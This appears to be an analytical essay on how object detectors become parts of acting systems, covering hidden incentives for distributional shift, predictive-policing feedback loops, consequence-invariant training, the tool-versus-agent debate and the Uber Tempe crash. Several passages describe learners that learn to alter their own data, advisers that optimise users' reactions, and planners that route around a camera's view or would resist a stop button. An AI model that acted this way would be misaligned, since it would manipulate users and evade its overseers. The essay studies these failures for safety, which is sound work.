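Emptying the car park would improve the detector's score, but a training algorithm might never discover this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when learners discover that they can change their own data. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training.

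In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected loss by about 0.25 now, but lowers it by 1 in the next round if the other number has a variance of 1.

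Ordinary gradient descent did not lead the learner to exploit this opportunity, because each update was based only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often began to give up some current accuracy to make later numbers easier to predict.

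A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that considers only the current reward should never cooperate. Learners with plain training almost never did, but those with population-based training often did, even when selection took place after every step.

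Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is receiving the benefit when selection compares it with the others. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, learned the same correlation without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

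Context swapping, a remedy tried in the same study, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level of plain training in both tests. In small populations with very frequent selection, learners still cooperated in up to 20 per cent of moves.

Context swapping did not work in the more realistic experiment, which simulated a news recommender. The simulated users became more interested in topics they saw and drifted away if the articles did not suit them. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed the users faster. It caused more change than plain training only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so the less accurate ones apparently could not exploit the chance to change users.

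The results show that changing how learners are selected can change what they learn, even if the loss stays the same. A developer who compares versions of a detector by their performance after deployment is also selecting learners in this way. All of these environments are artificial, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs in practice.

### Two sites with the same rate

Data can also become distorted without any learner discovering an incentive. Suppose cameras watch two sites, A and B, where events happen at the same true rate of 10 per 100 hours. The detector finds every event while a camera is on. In the first week, the operators run the camera at A for 60 hours and the one at B for 40, so the expected number of detections is 6 at A and 4 at B.

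The operators then divide the next 100 hours in proportion to detections. A gets 60 hours again and produces about 6 more detections, while B gets 40 hours and produces about 4. The new detections are split in the same ratio as the hours, so the allocation stays at 60/40 instead of moving towards 50/50. An operator who looks only at the totals will conclude that A has 50 per cent more events.

If all the hours go to the leading site instead, B gets no more detections because nobody is watching it. These are the expected running totals:

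| Week | In proportion: A | In proportion: B | All to leader: A | All to leader: B | A's share, all to leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 4 | 87% |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 96 | 4 | 96% |

Real counts vary by chance, which can make the proportional rule worse. If the operators use only the previous week's detections, one site will eventually have a week with none. That site then gets no hours, so it can never record another detection. Site A ends up with all the hours 60 per cent of the time, because it started with 60 per cent of them.

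The operators can avoid the mistake by using the records to divide the number of detections by the hours watched. A has 6 detections in 60 hours and B has 4 in 40, so both have a rate of 0.1 per hour.

The distortion arises without any part of the system having a goal of watching A. The detector only reports what is in each frame, and the operators' rule is simple arithmetic. The distortion requires only that the hours depend on detections and limit how many can be made. The detector already makes no mistakes, so improving its accuracy would not remove the distortion.

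### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem in software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. In its basic model, an officer visits one of two areas each day and adds any crime found there to the record. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to the number of incidents already recorded there.

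This is a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability in which someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With starting counts of 6 for A and 4 for B, this is Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The split does not tend towards one half, although there is about a one-in-four chance that B ends up with more visits than A.

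In the model, if visits find crime 10 per cent of the time in one area and 11 per cent in the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. If patrols start evenly split, they find about 11 of every 21 new incidents in the second area. It then gets slightly more than half of the next visits, so its share of new incidents rises again. Crimes that residents report, which do not depend on patrols in the model, weaken this effect but do not remove it.

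Ensign and colleagues also simulated the process with historical incident records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. The simulation divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The area with more incidents should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but when the model learned only from what officers found, it eventually sent all of them there.

Their correction is to discard a larger share of incidents from places that police visit more often. Keeping 40 per cent of the detections at camera A and 60 per cent of those at camera B leaves 2.4 at each (6 × 0.4 and 4 × 0.6). They applied the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in year-long simulations. Without the filter, PredPol's allocations varied wildly from run to run. The filter kept them around the correct ratio, although they were still noisy.

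The mathematics supports the claim that a system can distort its data without having that as a goal. It is weaker evidence about actual policing, because Ensign and colleagues assume that the crime officers find and the crime residents report both reflect the true crime rate. They note considerable evidence that reporting is uneven, and say their correction might fail without this assumption.

### Training without regard to consequences

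*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to prevent a predictor from developing goals. The predictor would give probabilities as answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior and a fixed dataset.

In consequence-invariant training, the loss, the rule for updating weights and the choice between saved versions must not favour or penalise a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of someone using its answers. This rule still lets developers train the predictor to forecast those effects.

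The formal version is a symmetry condition. If relabelling future outcomes leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a number moves left or right along a line, and the forecast affects the odds of each direction. If left and right are otherwise equivalent, a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from every side, because any pull towards +5 needs an equal pull towards −5. It could still steer it towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not rule out all steering.

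Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define this as one that raises the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds answers it judges too risky. They group predictors by their loss and prove the following bound, with the symbols simplified:

`P(training gives a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R`

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

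They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and a plan to harm 100 users succeeds only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each user. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They expect C to be small because no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors.

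The proof is short, so most of the argument depends on the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues assume that R is small, that C is limited, that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to produce a harmful result, and that even the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. They say neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute the assumption that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

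The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor gains nothing in training from changing the world later, because the current training run uses a fixed dataset. This is their reply to the objection that a capable system trained to reduce prediction error might learn to make the world more predictable. They also argue that an inner optimiser of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, even if it arose without any reward for it, would still have to produce the same rare pattern of coordinated errors.

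The reply about fixed data is convincing for a detector. The reply about rare patterns is weaker, because a neural network's errors are often related. A detector that has not learned to recognise people in wheelchairs may miss them in thousands of images, and if such images are rare in training, this one gap barely raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues do not assume independent errors in their theorem, and they acknowledge that harmful patterns of error can stop being rare if they lie in directions where predictors vary easily without changing the loss. They would probably count the failure to detect wheelchair users as an honest mistake, which their argument doesn't cover.

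### Which practices keep the condition

The theorem is about a predictor that answers questions in words, so it does not directly apply to detectors. But developers of detectors can check their training against the rule about consequences.

Training on a fixed set of labelled images satisfies the rule if developers also choose between versions of the model by their scores on fixed test images. Developers can set class weights by hand without breaking the rule, but having a program adjust the weights after counting collisions would break it.

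Automatic labelling of deployment data is a less clear case. For example, a fleet of cars might upload footage for the current detector to label, and the next version might train on that labelled footage. Bengio and colleagues allow observations from deployment to enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but not to feed back into the current one. Periodic retraining can therefore satisfy this rule, but a detector that keeps updating itself from its own reports on the road would break it.

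Periodic retraining can still reproduce the problem of the two sites. If operators train a new detector on ten weeks of detections under the rule that sends all hours to the leader, 96 per cent of its examples will come from A. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for distorting the data, but it does not prevent the distortion. Automatic labels can also pass on mistakes. If the current version misses a cyclist, the cyclist is left out of the labels, and the next version is trained to make the same mistake. Human checks like those the SAM 3 team used reduce this problem.

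Selecting versions by user engagement breaks the rule. For example, a maker of doorbell cameras might test eight versions of a detector and keep the one whose users open the app most often. A version that raises more false alarms about strangers might well win. Choosing one of eight versions supplies only 3 bits of selection, equivalent to halving the candidates three times. But if the company repeats this for every release and trains each new version from the last winner, the selection adds up, even if nobody at the company wants to frighten customers.

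A carmaker that keeps whichever version led to the fewest crashes breaks the same rule, though for a much better reason. It can learn from crashes without breaking the rule by adding correctly labeled recordings of them to the next dataset. To make the car more cautious, it can lower the confidence threshold or change the braking rule, where an inspector can see the choice.

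## How a detector becomes part of a system that acts

The braking rule in a car is separate from the detector, so an engineer can change one without changing the other, and can use the same detector in very different systems. Suppose a detector uses a camera in a warehouse loading bay, where forklifts cross paths with people on foot, and reports "person", "forklift" and "pallet". The engineer could send these reports to a guard's screen, to a switch that cuts the forklifts' power, or to a program that steers them. People have debated how much safety depends on this choice since at least 2012, mostly with much more capable systems in mind.

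### Reporting the best action or carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the passage, which another writer reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, both kinds of program start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool because it scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver can reject in favor of another.

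Karnofsky argues that nearly all software separates scoring from execution, so programmers can leave the execution out. A program in this "tool mode" only displays its results. It has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, and so no reason to trick its user. He expects this to hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of task, so an AGI in tool mode could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

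The point about separation holds for a detector, which does less than Karnofsky's tool, Google Maps. Google Maps works out an action for the driver, so a programmer could turn it into an agent by replacing "display" with "execute". The detector in the loading bay only describes the scene. Before the system can act, someone has to add a rule or a planner that gets from "person, left side" to "stop", and that addition introduces the goals.

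Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that showing someone a plan is easy to describe in English but hard to specify in a program. A planner that outdoes human experts will produce plans they cannot check. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. The program therefore has to explain itself, and it must choose its explanations by some standard, such as how accurate the user's beliefs become. This makes the user's reaction part of what the program optimises. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he takes his own life in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

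Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* extends this argument and explicitly assumes that the AI is superintelligent. Armstrong argues that a plan achieves nothing if people reject it or stop it halfway, so the plans the AI ranks highest will be the ones people find hardest to refuse. He grants that tools seem very effective for finding a route between towns. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) adds that the best plan will often use the AI itself, since it is the most capable resource its owner has.

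These objections require a program that searches over plans, and some also require it to model the people who read them. The detector does neither, and the guard can check a box by looking at the picture. But Yudkowsky also makes a point about ordinary software that applies to a detector without any assumption about intelligence. Karnofsky expected AI to consist of tools because he thought most programs make suggestions, and Yudkowsky answers that most do not. A car changes its fuel mixture and applies stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Programmers usually keep a person involved only where the advice is worth the cost and the delay.

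### The pressure to take the person out

Gwern Branwen develops the point about cost in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which counts image classifiers among the tools. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, which describes the limit on how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a person accounts for half the time in a trading decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the program improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay and also loses the skill needed to check the program.

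In the loading bay, suppose the detector takes 10 milliseconds and the guard takes 2 seconds to look up and press a stop button. Removing the guard would make the response about 200 times faster, whereas an instantaneous detector would shorten it by only half a per cent. A forklift moving at 3 metres per second travels 6 metres while the guard reacts and 3 centimetres while the detector runs. Here commercial pressure and the safety case both favour automation, which is probably why emergency braking has met so little resistance.

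Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose not to act, so given enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also learn more by choosing what to learn from. The essay gives examples of image networks that choose which parts of a picture to examine, request the training images they most need, or learn from users' rewards whether a result was useful.

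For a detector, this argument mixes two different kinds of choice. A program that picks the most informative labelled images will train a better detector, but it won't give the detector any more influence over the loading bay. Rewards from users, however, break the rule behind consequence-invariant training. The economic argument is therefore stronger for detectors than the one about intelligence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the economic argument for language models, which companies make more agentic because users want it.

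*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) disputes how far the pressure goes. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler thinks such a collection could eventually perform any task, including developing new services, without forming a single agent that maximises something. He argues that a general agent would offer no compelling extra value, and that competition would give people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions.

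Drexler also answers the worry about manipulation by arguing that a program can optimise its advice for the results of following it, without optimising for whether the client follows it. He accepts that competition may still favour appealing messages over good ones, and that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents.

Drexler and Gwern agree about the loading bay more than the titles of their work suggest. A switch that cuts a forklift's power removes a person from a decision, as Gwern predicts, but it is still a bounded service with one task, as Drexler describes. They disagree about larger decisions, such as how to run the warehouse. Drexler was writing about general AI, but his model fits a detector easily because a detector is already a bounded service. It is harder to say what the other services do with the detector's output.

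### From watching video to moving a robot arm

Researchers at Meta carried out this conversion on a real perception model, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding patches of each clip and having the network predict the learned features of the hidden parts. Predicting features rather than pixels lets it follow a moving object without predicting the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2 does not draw boxes around objects, but other programs can use its features to recognise objects and movements. With a small network added on top, it could also guess what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The right action was among its five guesses about 40 per cent of the time, averaged over kinds of action.

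The videos included no record of motor commands, so the model had no information about what a robot's movements would do. Assran and colleagues froze its weights and added a second network with 300 million parameters. This network predicts the features of the next camera image from the features of the current one, the position of the arm and a proposed movement. Each movement is represented by seven numbers for the changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of the gripper.

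The predictor was trained on less than 62 hours of video in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The original model had been trained on more than 16,000 times as much ordinary video. The robot recordings included failures, and the training used no labels for what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded.

A user gives the system its goal as a photograph, for example of the hand holding a cup. The planner then looks for the movement that minimises this score, with the symbols slightly simplified:

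`score(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖`

Here a is a proposed movement, s is the arm's position, and z and z_goal are the features of the current image and the goal photograph. P is the predictor, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. In the reported comparison, the planner tries 800 random movements, shifts its sampling towards those with the lowest scores, and repeats this ten times. The arm then makes the best movement, which is at most about 13 centimetres long. The camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to compute.

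The frequent new pictures help because the predictions are imperfect. In one test the correct movement was 10 centimetres sideways, but the movement with the lowest score was about 5 centimetres. That movement still brings the hand closer, and the next search can correct for the rest.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by copying demonstrations, which they also trained on the full version of the same robot dataset. The success rates below average ten trials per task in each laboratory:

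| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The samples are small, so chance may partly explain why picking up and placing the cup succeeded more often than merely grasping it. The researchers also helped with the longer tasks by supplying two extra photographs of intermediate stages, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of steps. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

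Even so, the system predicts what its movements will do and selects them to meet an objective, which the video model could not do. It therefore arguably meets the planning premise of the power-seeking argument. It also differs from a detector in the rewiring test. If someone reversed the arm's controls and trained the predictor on recordings from the reversed arm, the planner would send the opposite commands and still reach the cup. But the system searches only one movement ahead and has no representation of being switched off, so it is far from meeting the other premises.

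V-JEPA 2 became part of a system that controls a robot arm without any change to the perception model itself. An inspector who had found no planning in V-JEPA 2 before the conversion would have been right, and the finding would still be true of the frozen weights inside the robot system, but it would be little help in predicting what the arm does. The 2026 safety argument for disinterested predictors has the same limit, because it leaves out the agents that people build around a predictor.

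### A language model that calls a detector

When a language model controls the detector, making it part of a system that acts requires no robot data and sometimes no training. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) describes an agent that decides whether a named thing is in a picture. A language model gets up to ten turns and can call SAM 3 to outline objects. Its instructions require it to call SAM 3 at least once before deciding, and to zoom in on any outline before accepting it. They also warn that an empty result does not necessarily mean the thing is absent.

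The language model can therefore overrule the detector both when it finds something and when it finds nothing. In the loading bay, it could reject an outline of a "person" that is actually a coat on a hook, or try "worker in a hood" after "person" returns nothing. This could correct some of the detector's mistakes, but the detector's measured error rate is no longer the error rate of the whole system.

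*SpatialClaw* (2026) offers the detector SAM 3 to an agent that reasons about space. The agent can use it to outline objects in an image or throughout a video, or to check whether an object is present. The calling program uses the detector as one function in a software library.

Some work moves in the other direction, from agents towards tools. *SAM3-I* (2025) criticises having a language model repeatedly call SAM 3, because this takes more computation and can reduce a detailed request to an oversimplified phrase. For example, "the forklift nearest the open door" might become "forklift". SAM3-I removes these repeated calls by training the perception model to take the whole instruction, which still only specifies what to outline, and return the outlines in a single pass. Here efficiency favoured a better tool over an agent, as one would expect from Drexler's model.

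### One camera, three arrangements

The loading bay example shows how much the system's goals, the means of stopping it and the value of safety tests depend on what engineers add to the detector. Suppose the detector misses one person in 100 in every case.

When a guard reads the detector's output, the goals belong to the guard and the managers who wrote the guard's instructions. Nothing moves in response to a detection unless the guard acts, so the guard can stop the process by doing nothing. The managers can still learn how many people the detector will miss by testing it on pictures from the bay, but they can't learn from that test whether the guard will notice the alerts, or will stop watching the bay directly because the screen is usually right.

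A fixed rule can act instead. It might cut a forklift's power whenever the detector reports a person inside a painted zone with a confidence above 0.5. The engineer has then written the goal into the rule, where an inspector can read it. A supervisor can turn the rule off or change the zone, but nobody can step in during the few milliseconds between a detection and a stop. If the lighting and the crowd resemble those in the test, the test results carry over fairly directly, so one missed person in 100 means roughly one failed stop in 100. The engineer also has to measure the braking distance. If workers learn that forklifts always stop for them, they may start walking in front of them, and the old test pictures will no longer represent the bay.

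In the third arrangement, a planner steers driverless forklifts. It scores possible routes by how many pallets they deliver, subtracts a penalty for passing close to a detected person, and sends each forklift along the route with the highest score. People wrote the scoring rule but did not choose the routes, and the routes that score well may surprise them. The penalty applies only to people the detector reports. A route behind tall racks, out of the camera's view, therefore gets no penalty even if people are there, and the planner will favour it although no one intended the forklifts to avoid the camera.

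A stop button still works on this planner. To have a reason to avoid being stopped, the planner would need a model of the bay that included the button and how pressing it affects deliveries. A simple route planner has no such model, but a language model controlling the forklifts might.

Tests of the detector alone are least informative here, because the planner selects among its outputs. Say that at the change of shift there are 20 possible routes, each with a different person on it, so the forklift ought to wait. The planner will send it out if the detector misses any one of the 20 people. If m is the miss rate, n is the number of routes and the misses are independent, the chance of this is:

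`P(at least one route looks clear) = 1 − (1 − m)^n`

With m at 0.01 and n at 20, the chance is 18 per cent. A detector that fails once in 100 times is now part of a system that makes the wrong decision almost once in five, and each wrong decision sends the forklift to where the undetected person is standing. This is a bad case, and the chance is lower when some routes really are clear, as they will be on a quiet afternoon. But any planner that searches many options for one that looks good will tend to find the detector's mistakes.

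### Whether a better detector makes the system more dangerous

Improving perception might make these systems more dangerous if perception is what lets them act. There is some evidence that their ability to act does depend on perception. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's features to a robot control model raised its success rates by 7.4 and 6.7 per cent on two benchmarks. In a test with a real robot, the improved model beat the original using a fifth as many recorded demonstrations.

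Perception is only part of a robot's ability, however. In simulated examples from *D-JEPA* (2026), two systems start from an identical state, and one grasps the object while the other carries out its whole sequence of movements and fails. The difference therefore lies in how they turn the same scene into action. The examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

More ability does not necessarily mean more danger. In the loading bay, the number of times that a forklift heads towards someone unnoticed depends on how often people and forklifts meet, how often the detector misses the person, and how often nobody else catches the miss. The invented figures below multiply the three:

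| Arrangement | Encounters per day | Detector misses | Misses nobody else catches | Unnoticed people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector, human driver | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 |
| Better detector, human driver | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Better detector, no driver | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |
| Better detector, no driver, more traffic | 5,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 5 |

If nothing else changes, the better detector removes nine-tenths of the danger. If the company then removes the drivers, the figure rises from 0.2 to 1, because nobody is left to catch the misses. That is still below the original level of 2, which the figure passes only when the company also runs five times as much traffic. A defender of the claim can fairly answer that companies buy better detectors in order to make these changes, and that Gwern's economic argument explains why. But then the claim depends on what companies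 do with the improvement, and they could keep the drivers or limit the traffic. The crash record of automated vehicles is better evidence on this than an invented warehouse.

The planner can also cancel out the improvement by comparing more routes. With the better detector, the chance of a wrong decision at the change of shift falls from 18 to 2 per cent. If the company also gives the planner more computing power, and the planner uses it to compare 200 occupied routes instead of 20, the chance rises back to 18 per cent. An engineer who tests only the detector will see a tenfold improvement and miss the change in the planner.

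The claim is more convincing when the system's purpose is harmful, as with weapons that use detectors. A planner or a person who wants to hit people will do more damage if the detector finds all of them. Errors then protect potential victims, but not reliably, because a bystander may be hit instead when the detector misses a target.

For most other uses, making perception worse would not improve safety, because people could still build planners, and those planners would run into more people. Better detectors can also restrain agents directly. Drexler argues that separate AI services allow some systems to check others. In the loading bay, the company could install a second camera with its own detector and a fixed rule that cuts the power when a person is in a forklift's path, whatever route the planner has chosen. If the second detector also misses one person in 100, and its misses are unrelated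 to those of the first, the 18 per cent falls to about 0.2 per cent.

If the company saves money by running the same detector twice on the same picture, the figure stays at 18 per cent because the second copy misses the same people. Two different detectors can also share gaps if their developers trained them on similar photographs, so adding a second one would probably help, but less than if their misses were unrelated. A manager who is losing deliveries to false alarms can also easily weaken the check by raising its confidence threshold.

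## What happens when a perception model is wrong

The consequences of a detector's error depend on the rest of the system and on the people who rely on it. Missing a person in a holiday photograph is harmless, but the same error can kill someone when the detector is in a car. Most people who rely on a detector use it to keep some activity under control, so this section begins with what control requires.

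### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". A goal counts only if achieving it requires some action, so someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. The system that pursues a goal need not be the one that set it. For example, a person sets an office thermostat to 20 degrees, and the thermostat keeps the office at that temperature.

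On this account, control has four requirements. Somebody must be able to set goals and change them. The system needs a control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening that keeps something on course. It also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard will fail even with a perfect thermostat. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit those of the whole.

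A driverless car automates sensing, planning and acting, but its detector does only the sensing. The planner and brakes rely on the detector's output, so even if they work perfectly, the car can take the wrong action when the detector is wrong.

Chin and colleagues distinguish several kinds of sensing failure, mostly with everyday examples, and each has a counterpart in a detector:

| Kind of failure | Their example | Counterpart in a detector |
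|---|---|---|
| Near-total failure | A truck driver faces a low sun | Glare washes out the camera image |
| Too little detail | A driver without his glasses misses a child | A distant pedestrian covers too few pixels |
| Out-of-date information | A party relies on an old opinion poll | A tracker reports where a cyclist was a second ago |
| Bias | A bus company counts only riders who use its app | Training photographs include few wheelchair users |

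People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. If the camera in a warehouse loading bay fogs up, the company can no longer reliably keep forklifts away from workers.

The reaction to an error can do more damage than the error. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI system for monitoring a border becomes unreliable. The government sends troops to cover the gap, and the neighbouring country takes this as preparation for an attack, so a small, repairable fault could lead to a serious and lasting conflict.

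### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one Uber operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed.

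The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video of the operator. The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software combined their signals and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".

*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more detail about the last second and a half. Together the two accounts give this sequence:

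| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console, where her phone is |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle; the car is doing 44 mph | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changes the classification, including to "other" and bicyclist | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Treats her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
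| 1.2 | Classifies her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was roughly 100 metres away, which was early enough for it to stop. A rough calculation from Uber's limits on automatic braking gives a stopping distance of about 40 metres. The system would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object.

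The detection did not help because the software stopped using an object's previous positions whenever its classification changed. It normally used those positions to predict where the object would go next. Suppose a woman walks across a road at 1.4 metres per second. After two seconds of tracking, she has moved 2.8 metres sideways, and a simple extrapolation would predict that she will soon be in the car's lane. If the software then changes her label from "vehicle" to "bicycle" and drops the earlier positions, it has no record that she was moving sideways.

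Without a tracking history, the software predicted an object's path from its label. It could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept detecting her and classifying her as a pedestrian, which it did not do with Herzberg.

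The label "other" was dangerous because Uber's system assumed that an object it could not identify would stay still. A cautious system would leave more room for such an object, because it might move unpredictably.

### From a wrong label to a collision

By the time the system calculated that a collision was imminent, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how fast the braking force could build up. At the permitted rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, but only 1.2 seconds remained.

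The software also held back the brakes for one second in any emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

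If the car had braked at the permitted rate without the delay, it would have hit at about 31 mph instead of 39, by a rough calculation. Investigators noted that the car could brake harder than Uber's software allowed.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off when Uber's system was in control. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

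The investigators called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that usually works. They did not put all the blame on her. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, which left one person with more to do and nobody beside her to notice that she was looking at a phone. Fortune (2019) reported that this change came less than five months before the crash. Uber also rarely checked the video from inside its cars.

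After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle a different situation. Several of Uber's changes did not involve recognising people better. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it braked even when it could only soften a collision. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems on, brought back the second operator and monitored the operators' attention in real time.

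Chin and colleagues list the crash as a sensing failure because the system did not classify Herzberg correctly or predict her path. That is fair but incomplete. The rule that discarded her history turned an uncertain label into a wrong prediction, the delay came from a decision about false alarms, and the limits on braking weakened the intervention. Chin and colleagues' discussion of the Challenger space shuttle disaster supports this broader reading. They trace the disaster both to a rubber seal that could not cope with the cold and to pressure on NASA to launch frequently, and they argue that an investigator who considers only one kind of failure may miss how to prevent the next accident.

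### Accidents in which no part breaks

The driving system in Tempe reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Traditional accident analysis looks for a broken component, so it can miss accidents like this one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a different method, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical industries.

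STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a driver or a company, tries to keep a process within safe limits. It sends commands through actuators and receives information through sensors. An accident can happen when this control loop no longer keeps the process within those limits. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the procedure for finding how that could happen.

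The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what. The next step is to go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe. For emergency braking, the possibilities are:

- The car does not brake when it should.
- The car brakes when it should not.
- The car brakes too early or too late.
- The car stops braking too soon or brakes for too long.

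Finally, the analyst looks for ways in which each of these could come about, including ways in which every component works as designed.

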